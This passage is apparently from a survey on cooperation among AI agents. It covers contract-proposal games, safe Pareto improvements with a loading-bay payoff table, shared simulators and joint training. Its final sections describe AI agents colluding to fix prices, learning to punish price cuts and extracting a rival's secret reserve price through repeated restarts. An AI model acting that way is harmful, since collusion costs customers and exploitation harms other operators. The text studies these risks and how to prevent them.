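Christoffersen and colleagues prove a general result for games in which everyone can observe the state and all actions. One agent proposes a contract, which takes effect only if everyone accepts it. If the proposer can choose from a wide enough range of contracts, the agents maximise their total reward in every equilibrium that doesn't rely on empty threats. However, the proposer takes the entire gain. Station A could charge B a signing fee of 2, so that A earns 5 and B earns 1, which is what B would get without a contract. Limiting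 the size of payments could make the split fairer, but might prevent some useful contracts. Letting several agents propose contracts can lead to worse outcomes overall.

Payments matter most when cooperation would otherwise hurt one side. In one of the paper's simulations, an ambulance is stuck behind several cars approaching a merge. Each step of delay reduces the ambulance's reward by 100 and each car's by 1, so the cars have no reason to let it pass unless it pays them. Total reward was much higher with contracts than when the agents learned separately without them. In the more complex games, agents trained with the paper's full method almost always earned at least as much total reward as agents trained jointly to maximise it. However, all the agents learned in the same simulation, which gave them plenty of practice with each other's responses to contracts that privately trained agents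 wouldn't have.

Agents in this model can't break a contract, because the payments are part of their rewards. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026) simulates a marketplace where software also enforces signed contracts, and an agent that breaches one pays its victim 6, twice the value of a traded unit. Real operators would need someone to detect breaches and collect the money. If a seller gains 3 by keeping goods it promised to deliver, and the buyer can prove the breach only half the time, the expected penalty is also 3 and no longer deters the seller.

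### Agreements that leave no operator worse off

Before signing a contract, operators have to judge what they would get without one. This is easy in the prisoner's dilemma, where both expect a price war. In chicken, each operator may expect the other to back down, and then even a fair coin toss looks like a loss to both. In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) study agreements that avoid this problem. These agreements, called safe Pareto improvements, leave every operator at least as well off as without the agreement, however the agents would have played the original game. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced the idea in 2022, in a version where operators could give their agents different payoffs to pursue.

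Suppose agents from companies A and B are disputing a loading bay, and each can insist or yield. The payoffs come from Sauerberg and Oesterheld's example. B can also give up the bay for good, which is worth 8 to A and nothing to B. B's agent would never choose this, because yielding always earns B more.

The companies agree to treat "insist" and "yield" as signals and commit to what they will do after each pair of signals. For example, if A's agent insists and B's yields, B gives up the bay and A pays B 3. If both insist, a random draw produces a real deadlock 5 times in 12, and otherwise both yield. The table shows the original payoffs, then the new ones.

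| | B insists | B yields |
|---|---|---|
| **A insists** | −9, −9 → −2, −2 | 5, 1 → 5, 3 |
| **A yields** | 1, 5 → 3, 5 | 3, 3 → 4, 4 |

Each new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5. This rescaling doesn't change which choice is best in any situation, so the agents have no strategic reason to play differently. No payoff falls, because none of the original ones was above 5. A company that was sure its rival would yield still gets 5, and each company's average payoff from a deadlock rises from −9 to −2.

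The guarantee assumes that the agents play both games in the same way. Language models may not, since merely changing the currency unit usually altered their relative prices in Tran and Yu's tests. The agreement must also bind both companies after the signals are known, when B would rather keep the bay and A would rather not pay. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) considers commitments that others can verify only afterwards. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) builds the agreement into programs that read each other's code and switch to a better outcome if their default choices would lead to a bad one. This again depends on each operator running the program it disclosed.

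Many games have several safe improvements, and the companies may disagree about which to adopt. In Sauerberg and Oesterheld's tests on randomly generated games, improvements were much more common when payments were allowed, but agreeing on one tended to be harder. If the talks fail, the companies play the original game and have lost only the time they spent negotiating.

### Training together

Joint training exposes the most, because operators let their agents learn from one another before deployment. Using a shared simulator only for testing exposes less. It could show that one company's robots move right while another's move left, that one agent treats another's idea of fairness as cheating, or that agents flood a shared system with requests. It could also show what agents do when a payment fails or a partner breaks a contract. Madmon and Tennenholtz suggest using simulated environments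 to test mediators as well as agents.

Even if operators keep their software private, an agent's behaviour in the simulator can reveal trade secrets. Suppose a seller's agent accepts any offer at or above a secret minimum between 0 and 100 euros. A buyer that can restart the negotiation can halve the remaining range with each offer, and so find the minimum to within a cent in 14 tries. A neutral host could limit the number of restarts, replace real costs with invented ones and report only where the agents failed to work together. Tests run with these precautions would still be useful for checking shared conventions, but they would show less about how the agents bargain when real money is at stake.

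Training together is riskier than testing because an agent that plays thousands of games against a rival may learn that rival's weaknesses, as the extorters and the attackers of the Go program did.

### When cooperation becomes collusion

Cooperation between agents can benefit everyone, as when delivery robots stop blocking each other, but it can also harm outsiders, as when petrol stations end a price war and drivers pay more. Conitzer and Oesterheld acknowledge that society generally wants firms to compete on price, and Tewolde and colleagues warn that the mechanisms they tested could also support collusion.

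Disclosure can have this effect even without a contract. Duclaux and colleagues simulated programs that had partial information about their rivals and cooperated only if they were sufficiently sure whom they faced. When the programs needed to be 80% sure, every equilibrium was mutual defection if the information removed 47% of the uncertainty about the rival's identity. At 48%, full cooperation became possible and every simulated population reached it. How sharp this threshold is depends on an assumption about an unsolved problem in logic, but under the opposite assumption full cooperation still appeared at high transparency. If the programs set prices, a small increase in disclosure could cost customers a lot.

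A mediator can cause the same harm if it counts only the operators' payoffs. In the earlier example of two wholesalers, if a mediator made both report their true costs, their customers would lose more than the wholesalers gained. Madmon and Tennenholtz suggest including affected outsiders in the model as players. A mediator that included the customers would not stop the wholesalers from misreporting their costs.

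If two petrol stations signed the contract with the payment of 1.5, it would be a price-fixing agreement, which competition law already prohibits. A shared simulator is harder to judge. The stations might use it only to check that their agents understand each other's messages. But if the agents also set prices there, they could learn to punish price cuts, as Calvano and colleagues' Q-learners did when trained together. Operators could reduce this risk by keeping pricing out of the simulator and letting a regulator inspect its logs. They could also disclose pricing code only to the regulator, which would help it audit the agents without giving rival agents the information they need to collude.
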